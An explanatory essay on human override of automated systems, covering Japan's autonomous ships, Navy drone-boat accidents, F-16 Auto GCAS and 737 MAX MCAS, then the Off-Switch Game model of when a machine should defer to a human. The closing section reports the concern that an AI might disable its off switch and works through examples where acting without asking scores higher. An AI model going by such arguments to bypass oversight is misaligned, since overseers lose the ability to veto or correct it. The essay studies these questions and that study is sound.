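The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, started the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to deal with a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. The programme's ferry, the *Olympia Dream Seto*, is about 66 metres long and carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. It began commercial service under the new rules in December 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). The *Genbu*, a 135-metre container ship built for the programme, passed its inspection in January 2026. Two more cargo ships passed in March, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

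The foundation describes all four ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars, where it means that the software can drive without human intervention in a particular area and under certain conditions. The DFFAS+ Consortium, the group of companies building the system, qualifies the term in *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, a project outline from before the four ships entered service. It explains that a car reaches Level 4 through its system alone, while a ship reaches it through the system together with the way people operate it. The ship changes its level of automation during the voyage, and people keep a look-out or steer when necessary.

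The outline describes five states:

| State | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous | Navigates | Takes no part in steering the ship |
| Monitoring, "mind on" | Navigates, with little margin before it must drop to a lower state | Keeps the system's condition in mind from time to time |
| Monitoring with approval | Acts once a person approves | Checks the system from time to time and approves its actions |
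| Track control | Follows a set track | Keeps constant watch on the ship and its surroundings |
| Manual | At most, holds a heading | Steers |

The software waits for a person to approve its plan only in the third state, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the first two, it can turn the ship without approval. A central program tracks the condition of the navigation, engine and communication systems to help determine the state, but the master has final responsibility. In an emergency, the ship should immediately go back to operating as a conventional ship under the master's control.

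In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), Satoru Kuwahara, the programme's project director and a former seafarer who joined the shipping company in 1994, says the system is not meant to run without people all day and all year. The bridge may be empty, but people stay on the ship and intervene when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is much higher, or when the system becomes less stable. They therefore take over at the most difficult moments, as Bainbridge warned.

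The ferry's crew may use the software less than the "Level 4" label suggests. In a news item carried by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the ferry's operator said it aimed to make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*, the system can adjust course and manage steering and propulsion, and the crew can override it manually in an emergency.

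Staff on shore can also help. Under the consortium's plan, two people would keep watch around the clock in a centre that monitors several ships, and a master or chief engineer could assist a particular ship from a separate booth. Senior staff there would make the final decisions in managing the fleet, while the ship's master would keep final responsibility within the ship's own system. The plan does not specify whose view would prevail if staff at the centre wanted a ship to continue into fog and its master wanted to stop, though SOLAS V/34-1 would favour the master.

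#### How the software chooses a turn

The consortium's collision-avoidance program tries to copy the preferences of experienced navigators. It gives each possible combination of course and speed a score:

score = preference − risk

Preference is highest for keeping the present course and speed. It falls as the ship turns further or slows down, because navigators generally dislike slowing and want the shortest route. Risk depends on the other ships. The program chooses the course and speed with the highest score. In the consortium's example, another ship is crossing from ahead on the starboard side, and the program chooses a 20° turn to starboard without slowing.

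This is the turn that the officer in the ferry example wanted to avoid because she had seen fishing boats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores her options like this:

| Action | Preference | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Turn 20° to starboard | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Slow down | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The program turns. If it had data on the fishing boats and raised the risk of turning to 60, turning would score only 20, and the program would slow down as the officer wanted. An officer could therefore advise the program if she could enter a sighting that changed the risk, but the consortium's outline describes no way to do so. She could refuse the turn in the approval state or take over in any state. Otherwise, the program would use the preferences of navigators who were not there that night.

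#### Who approved the ships

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) approved all four ships under standards that took effect in June 2025. *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) sets out four stages of inspection, from the design documents to trials in the waters where the ship will operate. The applicant first tests the collision-avoidance software in simulation. The tests begin with 84 basic encounters with one or two other ships and move on to harder cases, such as a vessel that moves unexpectedly, nearby fishing boats, or traffic that leaves no route for avoiding a collision. Some scenarios come from past accidents.

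Experts then judge the results. Kokubun (2026) explains in *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* that the software must avoid every ship it meets one on one and must not endanger the conventionally operated ships around it, which the ministry's method treats as a matter of good seamanship. The navigators who tried Wärtsilä's AIM system had complained that its advice overlooked conflicts among other ships. Under Japan's method, experts at least consider such conflicts before approval, when they have time to do so.

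A ship that passes the earlier stages first operates as an "initial MASS", in which a human must intervene in every task the navigation system performs. The ferry passed the inspection for this stage in July 2025 and the final inspection that December. The crew may then use the system without its developers on board.

Inspectors also check that the fallback and override work. But the simulations Midorikawa describes test the software's choices, not whether a sailor who has just come from another part of the ship would choose better.

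#### What the operating figures count

The consortium has published figures for an earlier trial, in February and March 2022, in which the container ship *Suzaku* sailed from Tokyo to Ise Bay and back.

| | Outward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Length of voyage | 20 hours 10 minutes | 19 hours 38 minutes |
| Time with the system running | 19 hours 39 minutes | 19 hours 34 minutes |
| Share of the voyage | 97.4% | 99.7% |
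| Manoeuvres to avoid other ships | 107 | 34 |

Riviera reported that full autonomy was active for 99% of the journey and that the ship avoided up to 500 other ships. The consortium gives figures that average 98.5% and says the number of ships avoided could not be totalled.

These percentages measure time, which is a poor guide to how much human judgement the ship needed. The system was not running for 31 minutes of the outward voyage, and the figures do not show whether that was a planned stretch near a port or a series of encounters it could not handle. If a person had prevented a collision by taking over for one minute, the result would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The consortium does not report how many interventions or false alerts there were with these results.

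On the outward voyage, the software made 107 manoeuvres in about 20 hours, about one every 11 minutes. If a person approved each one, they had steady work and might soon have begun approving manoeuvres without much thought. If nobody approved them, the master was responsible for manoeuvres selected by somebody else's software.

All these numbers come from the system's makers and from a trial on a different ship. The Nippon Foundation's announcement of March 2026 gives no comparable figures for the four ships in service. The government is collecting its own data. MLIT's meeting notice *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) scheduled an interim report on changes in crew workload for 5 August 2026. A log of who started each takeover, and whether experts later thought it necessary, would reveal more about the override than workload data would.

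### The US Navy's drone boats

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed naval vessel out of a marina in California when the uncrewed vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had received "an inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

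The second accident happened a few weeks later, during a test of drone boats off the California coast. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled and that another hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The moving boat went over the stalled one's deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

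The Pentagon wants boats that can travel in swarms without human command, and its Defense Innovation Unit had acquired technology for the tests. Nobody was on board the two boats that collided, and the people running the test were elsewhere. The published accounts do not include what would have alerted them to a problem or what controls they had for taking over. The only official explanation concerns the capsized support boat. The Navy and both builders declined to comment to Reuters on the accidents.

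The towed vessel's engine could respond to a command during the tow, and the support boat's captain, who was in the most danger, did not stop it in time. A switch that disconnected the engine before towing would have protected him without requiring him to notice anything or react.

The failure of human control in the collision is harder to explain. The operators may have had no way to stop the moving boat, may have been too busy with the stalled boat to use a stop command, or may have sent one without effect. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software directing the boats. If a stop command had to pass through the same connection, it could have failed when that connection did. The MASS Code's independent override is meant to prevent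 this on cargo ships.

After the June accident, the Navy halted the exercise for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures. Reuters reported that the Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The accidents are weak evidence about merchant ships because they happened in tests of experimental boats, but they show that the people in charge of a test may be unable to stop a boat in time.

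### Relief for officers, or fewer officers

Kuwahara bases his case for automation on human limits. He recalls from his time at sea how little a look-out can see at night, and notes that eyesight and concentration decline with age. NYK is also putting the system on a car carrier. There it will gather information, analyse traffic and plan manoeuvres under the supervision of the crew, who can switch to manual steering at once. An officer with fewer routine tasks should have more attention for unusual ones.

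He also cites the common estimate that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea, though that figure, like accident reports, leaves out the accidents people prevent.

The argument is strongest if the officer keeps the time that the software saves. But Kuwahara also wants to use the software to reduce the crew. Larger coastal cargo ships normally have six people for navigation watches, two on each of three shifts. If software replaced one person in each pair, three would be enough. The remaining officer would have better sensors but would lose a colleague who might see something she missed or question her decision. On the *Royal Majesty*, it was the lookouts who saw the warning signs, although the officer ignored them.

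Kuwahara suggests that seafarers with an entry-level coastal licence might also operate ships that now require a higher one, much as some drivers hold a licence only for cars with automatic gearboxes. The comparison leaves out that the MEGURI2040 system may return control to the crew in heavy traffic, while drivers of automatic cars do not have to start changing gear by hand. If Bainbridge is right, these officers would need more skill and practice.

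The opposing view is that automation leaves masters responsible for decisions they did not make. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), a notice from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), repeats the IMO's rule that the master stays responsible even when ashore, without giving the federation's opinion. A master who was asleep when the software turned the ship could still fairly question whether he had decided anything.

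An operator could answer that the master chose to use the system, approved the voyage and could have taken over. This is reasonable for a risk the master knew about, such as using the system in waters full of fishing boats, but much less convincing for a fault that no one had told the master about.

Japan's main seafarers' union has publicly supported the programme. Mitsuharu Matsuura, president of the All Japan Seamen's Union, said at The Nippon Foundation's March 2026 announcement that the technology would reduce workloads, make life on board more rewarding and create a safer workplace. The event was held to celebrate the project, and in his published comment he did not discuss who would be responsible for the software's mistakes.

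Members of the ministry's study group were more cautious at their June 2025 meeting, according to MLIT's *第５回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2025), a summary that does not name the speakers. One asked whether the project should stop or add crew if it led to overwork. Another worried that training could become a formality, and wanted shipowners to receive it too. Officials said seafarers would need their training confirmed again for each ship because the systems differ. The summary also records a concern that if the shipowner did not employ the crew directly, it might be unclear who was responsible for training them.

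Whether workloads fall will depend on how many people stay on board. The *Genbu* has been sailing with eight or nine crew. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill on the ship to test whether six could handle the first response to an engine-room fire. With six, the person the software calls to the bridge may already be fighting the fire. A workload survey on a ship with its present crew could therefore show that the software makes the job easier, but not that it would still do so with two or three fewer people.

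## Two aircraft systems in which the machine overrides the pilot

Kuwahara's point about the limits of tired look-outs also supports letting software take the controls from a person. The IMO's 2026 code has no rule on when designers may allow this, and the Delft and Wuhan design leaves open whether the ship would obey a dangerous order. Two aircraft systems provide much better evidence. One pulls up F-16 fighters that are about to hit the ground. The other, on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners before they crashed.

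### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have fainted from the forces of a hard turn. Such crashes account for a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force lost over forty years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012).

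The Air Force first tried to prevent collisions with the ground by warning pilots. The warnings had to come early enough for pilots to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent the crashes either. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014, therefore flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds.

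The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It also scans a stored terrain map over a fan-shaped area ahead that bends into any turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and uses the highest point in each to build a side-view profile of the ground. If the predicted path touches this profile, the flight computer carries out the roll and pull-up, known as a fly-up.

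The software tests the escape path rather than the path the aircraft is on. A pilot can dive straight at a hillside without triggering a fly-up, as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill.

As a rough illustration, suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), losing 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about 135 metres of height, and a second spent rolling upright takes another 100. With no safety margin, the software would act about 235 metres above flat ground, a little over two seconds before impact. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound 200 metres higher.

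#### Why the system waits

Engineers measured how late a fly-up has to be for pilots to accept it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The time between that limit and the last moment when a recovery would clear the ground is called the "nuisance budget". A fly-up within this period comes after an alert pilot would have pulled up, but early enough to miss the ground.

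Waiting also makes it more likely that a pilot who is still diving needs help, because nearly every alert pilot pulls up before the last chance to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot has fainted in one of every 10,000 low dives. Five seconds before the last chance, 3,000 of the alert pilots might still be diving on purpose, so a system that acted then would override 3,000 alert pilots for each unconscious pilot it saved. Just before the last chance, perhaps one alert pilot would still be diving, so about half the fly-ups would save someone who could not act.

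The designers ranked three requirements for the system: it must do no harm, must not impede the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground, in that order. If trying to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system becomes inactive. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, gives the example of software that cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. The software then does nothing, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground.

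It makes sense to rank preventing collisions last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots can switch the system off, and if it interrupted them too often, it would soon be off when they needed it. An alert pilot is also no worse off with an inactive system than with none.

#### How a pilot can refuse

Pilots insisted on keeping final authority. On a test aircraft described by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the pilot could cancel a fly-up by pressing a paddle switch. Unless he did, the software ignored his attempts to roll or yaw during the recovery, but he could still pull up harder. The aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height during an override lasting 0.3 seconds, so even a brief mistaken override could be fatal. The version in service also has an override, Defence Blog reports.

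Two arrow-shaped marks on the display in front of the pilot warn of a fly-up. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said the marks helped them anticipate the system. The pilots also liked that the fly-up was the manoeuvre they had trained to make themselves, but they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had seen it work many times in tests, so ordinary squadron pilots might trust it less at first.

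Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot might use the marks to fly closer to the ground than before, relying on the system to save him. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had.

#### Lives saved and unwanted fly-ups

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the company that makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s since September 2014, possibly because it is older. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of the survivors was a trainee from an allied country who had fainted.

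Calling an incident a "save" means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves on another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite. This uncertainty matters more when the pilot might have recovered a second later than when the pilot was unconscious, where it hardly matters.

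There is less evidence on unwanted fly-ups. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates most of its fighters, reports that tests completed in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups "without a single failure". Testers flew at the ground on purpose, so the tests show that the recovery works when the aircraft needs it, but not how often the system interrupts ordinary flying. The count of lives saved cannot show this either, since a needless fly-up usually harms no one. An accurate comparison of benefits and drawbacks would need the number of fly-ups in service that pilots considered unnecessary, and the number they cancelled.

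Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two types of carrier aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and its repeated nose-down commands

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to correct the feel of the control column. The aircraft's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and further forward, which made the column feel lighter than regulations allow when the nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

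MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A 737 MAX has two sensors that measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

The pilots had two main ways to oppose MCAS. They could pull back on the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. They could also press a switch that moved the stabiliser itself back towards its proper position. The second method worked, but only briefly. According to the US aviation regulator's summary of the aircraft's redesign (FAA, 2020), releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, however short the pilot's press had been.

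By this description, each time the pilot used the switch to correct the aircraft, he reset MCAS so that it could act again. If he had not used the switch, MCAS would have moved the nose down only once, but that movement would have stayed uncorrected. The reset would have made some sense if the sensor had been right, because the nose would still have been too high after the pilot's correction. MCAS could not detect that the pilot was correcting for a false reading.

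Each command also moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of where it already was. If a is that amount and c is the pilot's correction in each round, the stabiliser is out of place after n rounds by

n(a − c)

Suppose, in invented units, that each MCAS command moves the stabiliser by a = 10, the pilot then reverses c = 7, and the elevators can make up for an error of 24. The first command moves the stabiliser 10 units out of place, and the pilot brings it back to 3. The second takes it to 13, and the sixth takes it to 25, which is more than the elevators can handle. A pilot who reversed the full 10 units every time could keep flying, but would have to keep correcting for as long as the sensor was wrong.

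On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the column stopped a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS bypassed that protection, according to *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) on Satcom Guru, a specialist's blog. A pilot who is about to raise the nose too far is already pulling back, so MCAS could not have done its job if pulling switched it off. The same movement could therefore indicate either that the aircraft was flying too slowly or that the pilot wanted MCAS to stop pushing the nose down, and the software could act on only one of these meanings.

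#### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, found that a faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, a system the pilots had not been told about. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor before mechanics fitted it to the aircraft.

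Another crew had similar problems on the aircraft's previous flight but landed safely. Their entry in the defect record was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. That flight is a rare documented case of a human override that worked. The record of it exists because an accident followed, as with the *Royal Majesty*.

Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the crash. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, so the crew had to work out what was moving the stabiliser while dealing with them. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

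#### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The main steps were to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The automatic system could not then undo the pilots' correction, but they had to identify the problem in time and have the strength to turn the wheel.

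Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the final Ethiopian report, whose statement of probable cause begins with repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a wrong sensor reading.

The NTSB disputed parts of that report. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documents misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reports that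 the NTSB's proposed cause included both the MCAS commands and the crew's inadequate use of the trim switch and engine thrust.

One body is from the airline's country and the other from the manufacturer's, so each had some reason to scrutinise the other side more closely. Their explanations are compatible, because a crew may be able to recover by doing the right things in the right order, and the design may still be at fault for requiring that of them. Regulators had asked airlines to give pilots written instructions but had not asked for formal training, so the Ethiopian pilots may have known what MCAS was without having practised countering it.

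The FAA required a design change so that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The MASS Code calls for "ample time" but contains no requirement as strict.

#### The redesign

The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. After pushing the nose down once, it cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value. Pressing and releasing the trim switch no longer resets it.

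The redesign also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so the pilots always have enough elevator movement left to control the aircraft. According to Boeing, pilots can override MCAS at this limit with the control column. In the invented example, the error would stop at 10 units, well within the 24 the pilot can handle.

This limit protects the pilot even if the other changes fail. If both sensors gave the same wrong reading, MCAS could still push the nose down needlessly, but the pilot could hold it up without first diagnosing the fault. The alert for disagreeing sensors is now standard, and pilots train on MCAS.

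### Comparing the two

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When the last escape is about to close | When one sensor shows a high angle | When both sensors agree on a high angle |
| For how long | One recovery, then it returns control | Again and again while the reading stays high and the pilot corrects | Once for each high angle |
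| Whether the pilot knows | The display shows it coming | Few pilots knew of it before the first crash | Pilots train on it |
| Whether a refusal holds | The pilot can cancel it or switch it off | The trim switch works for five seconds after release | The column can overcome it |

Auto GCAS takes much more control than MCAS did. It flies the whole aircraft and can cancel the pilot's stick inputs, while MCAS only moved the stabiliser. Yet Auto GCAS leaves the pilot more clearly in command, because the pilot can end its intervention and the system returns control when the danger has passed. How much authority a machine leaves the human therefore depends less on how much it can do in one intervention than on how often it can act and what happens after the person objects.

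During a fly-up on the test aircraft, a pilot who chose not to cancel it had a role close to an adviser's. He could make the recovery steeper, so his view had some effect, but he could not choose a different direction. He lost little by spending a few seconds in that role, because he commanded the aircraft before and after the fly-up.

The original MCAS did not use the pilot's objection even as advice. His trim switch moved the stabiliser, but it could not change the software's calculation that the nose was too high. The pilot at Nagoya had a similar problem, but he had selected the mode that was counteracting his inputs. MCAS started by itself, and the Lion Air crew could not identify what was happening. A crew could override MCAS only by switching off the stabiliser's motor.

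The cases suggest several conditions for a machine override of a person who is present and awake:

- The person has almost no time left, and doing nothing would probably be worse.
- Independent measurements agree that the danger is real. If they disagree, the machine leaves the person in control and reports the disagreement.
- The person knows beforehand that the machine can act and can see when it does.
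- The machine acts once, within a limit that the person can overcome, and then returns control.
- A refusal holds until the person withdraws it or the situation has clearly changed.

A disoriented pilot may be certain that he is climbing and cancel the fly-up that would have saved him. Removing the pilot's ability to cancel would prevent this, but it would also prevent a pilot from cancelling when he had noticed that the terrain map was wrong. The Air Force accepted the first risk, which seems right as long as the software cannot tell the two pilots apart. An unconscious pilot cannot cancel the fly-up, so allowing cancellation does not reduce protection in the cases where the system is most useful.

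### Why a ship is different

A fighter can avoid hitting the ground simply by climbing, because its engines are powerful enough to clear almost any terrain. Slower aircraft need more options, and according to the FAA VAIL Project, their systems consider at least three: a straight climb, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right. A ship can turn either way, slow down or stop, but other vessels or shallow water may block any of these.

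The closest equivalent to Auto GCAS would be software that prevents a ship from running aground, because a charted shoal, like a hill, doesn't move. But a ship has no single correct escape, which makes it harder to decide when to act. In an invented example, a ship at 12 knots is heading for a shoal. It needs a mile to stop and half a mile to turn away to port, and a ferry blocks the turn to starboard. To stop in time, it must begin five minutes before it would reach the shoal, but it can wait until two and a half minutes before to turn.

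If the ship's software works like Auto GCAS, it waits for the last possible escape and turns to port. If there are small boats to port that the sensors have missed, stopping would have been better, but the last chance to stop was two and a half minutes earlier. If the software instead stops the ship at five minutes, it will often interrupt an officer who was about to turn. This choice doesn't arise in a fighter, because its software has only one escape manoeuvre.

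Waiting to override also provides less information about an officer than about a pilot. In the head-on example, the last useful turn comes about two and a half minutes before the collision. An officer who has not turned by then may have fallen asleep, or she may have agreed over the radio that the other ship will turn. Unlike a hill, the other ship can also respond to the software's manoeuvre, perhaps by turning into it.

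However, software that has minutes to act can ask the officer first. If she orders a turn towards a charted shoal, it could sound an alarm and carry out the order only after she confirms it. It could call the master at the same time, and take over only if nobody answered. This would leave an alert officer in command and still protect a ship whose officer had collapsed. Waiting for confirmation could delay a turn that might be avoiding something else, so the software would need to obey at once whenever the shoal was still several minutes away.

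Software of this kind would not have helped on the *Royal Majesty* if it had used the same false position as the autopilot. If it had also used the radio-based receiver as an independent source, it would have detected the disagreement and, under the second condition, left the officers in control and displayed the reason. That message would have helped them more than an automatic turn.

A master may also run a sinking ship aground on purpose, because people can leave a ship on a beach more easily than one that is going down. Software that compares the ship's path with the chart cannot distinguish this from a mistake. An anti-grounding override that the master could not refuse would be hard to reconcile with SOLAS, which protects the master's judgement.

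## A formal model of when a machine should defer to a human

Software that has minutes to act can ask an officer before manoeuvring. Asking takes time and the officer may make a mistake, so a designer has to work out when asking is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. The paper addresses the concern that a capable AI system might disable its own off switch, but the model also fits software that is about to turn a ship.

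### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a machine. The machine has one possible action, such as a turn to starboard, which is worth U to the human. U is positive if the action would be better for her than stopping the machine, and negative if it would be worse. She knows U. The machine has only probabilities for the values U might take, but its objective is to get the best result for her. It moves first and has three options.

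| The machine's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

Acting at once includes anything that bypasses the human, such as disabling the switch. If the machine instead proposes the action and waits, it defers to her, and she can veto it.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The result of deferring is therefore the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Since the machine doesn't know U, it compares averages weighted by its probabilities, written E. Acting is worth E[U], stopping is worth 0 and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main result is that deferring is never the worse choice:

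E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. If the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives, because her veto sometimes prevents harm and her approval sometimes allows a benefit.

This holds even if the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, although it then gains little by waiting. The result requires her choice to depend on U. If something pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and stopping.

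The model doesn't assume that stopping the machine is safe. If carrying on would lead to a collision that does 50 units of harm and the turn to one that does 20, the turn is worth +30 compared with carrying on, and a rational officer allows it. But she may know that slowing down would avoid both collisions, and in the game she cannot order it. The theorem shows that a veto is better than no say, but it does not compare a veto with command.

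### How good the supervisor has to be

The numbers in the next two examples are invented and do not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose a manoeuvre is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect supervisor is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the manoeuvre is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

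0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than stopping as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so when the software is this uncertain, it is worth asking even a supervisor who is often wrong.

If better software raises the chance of +10 to 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e. Deferring is then better only if e is below 2/11, about 18%. A supervisor who errs 30% of the time was well worth asking in the first example, but here she lowers the average result. Her error rate is the same, but the software now proposes fewer bad manoeuvres for her to stop and more good ones for her to reject by mistake.

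Her two kinds of mistake don't matter equally. Let f be the share of good manoeuvres that she rejects, and m the share of bad ones that she lets through. In the second example, deferring is worth

9 − 9f − 2m

Even if a supervisor catches every bad manoeuvre, deferring to her is worse than acting if she rejects more than 2/9 of the good ones, or about 22%. One officer in the Storfjorden experiment replaced three out of four good manoeuvres. The formula probably overstates the harm of this, because an officer who takes over can choose another safe manoeuvre, while a veto loses the whole benefit of a good one.

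Waiting for her answer can also lower the payoff. If the loss is c, deferring to a perfect supervisor in the second example is worth 9 − c, and acting is better once c exceeds 2. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result depends on human feedback causing no such loss. When two ships are closing on each other, waiting does cause a loss, because the turn they need gets larger.

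#### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and when β is very large she might as well toss a coin. In the second example, a supervisor with β = 5 rejects 12% of the good manoeuvres and lets through 2% of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 7.9 and beats acting. With β = 10 she rejects 27% and lets through 12%. Deferring is then worth only 6.3, and the software does better to act.

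This model may overestimate how well supervisors perform at sea, where the encounters with the most at stake can also be the hardest to assess. The Storfjorden officers did worse in complex encounters than in simple ones.

If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the better of acting and stopping is

σ²r − |μ|p

Here r measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and p is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the machine at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch, because there is little uncertainty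 about what the car should do and the child's choices have little to do with whether it is driving well.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average result was best when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the machine less certain than its evidence justified led it to defer more readily but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

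### Hearing the answer and then choosing

A machine that defers to a human has to accept her answer, which gives her a veto. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that this is different from learning her opinion and then deciding for itself, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their result by analogy with the value of learning.

In one of Neth's examples, a digital assistant deciding whether to book a hotel considers every value of the booking between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a person whose answers are always right is worth 40.5. Because the gain is only 0.5, the assistant does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of the person's answers are misleading, for example because it mishears them.

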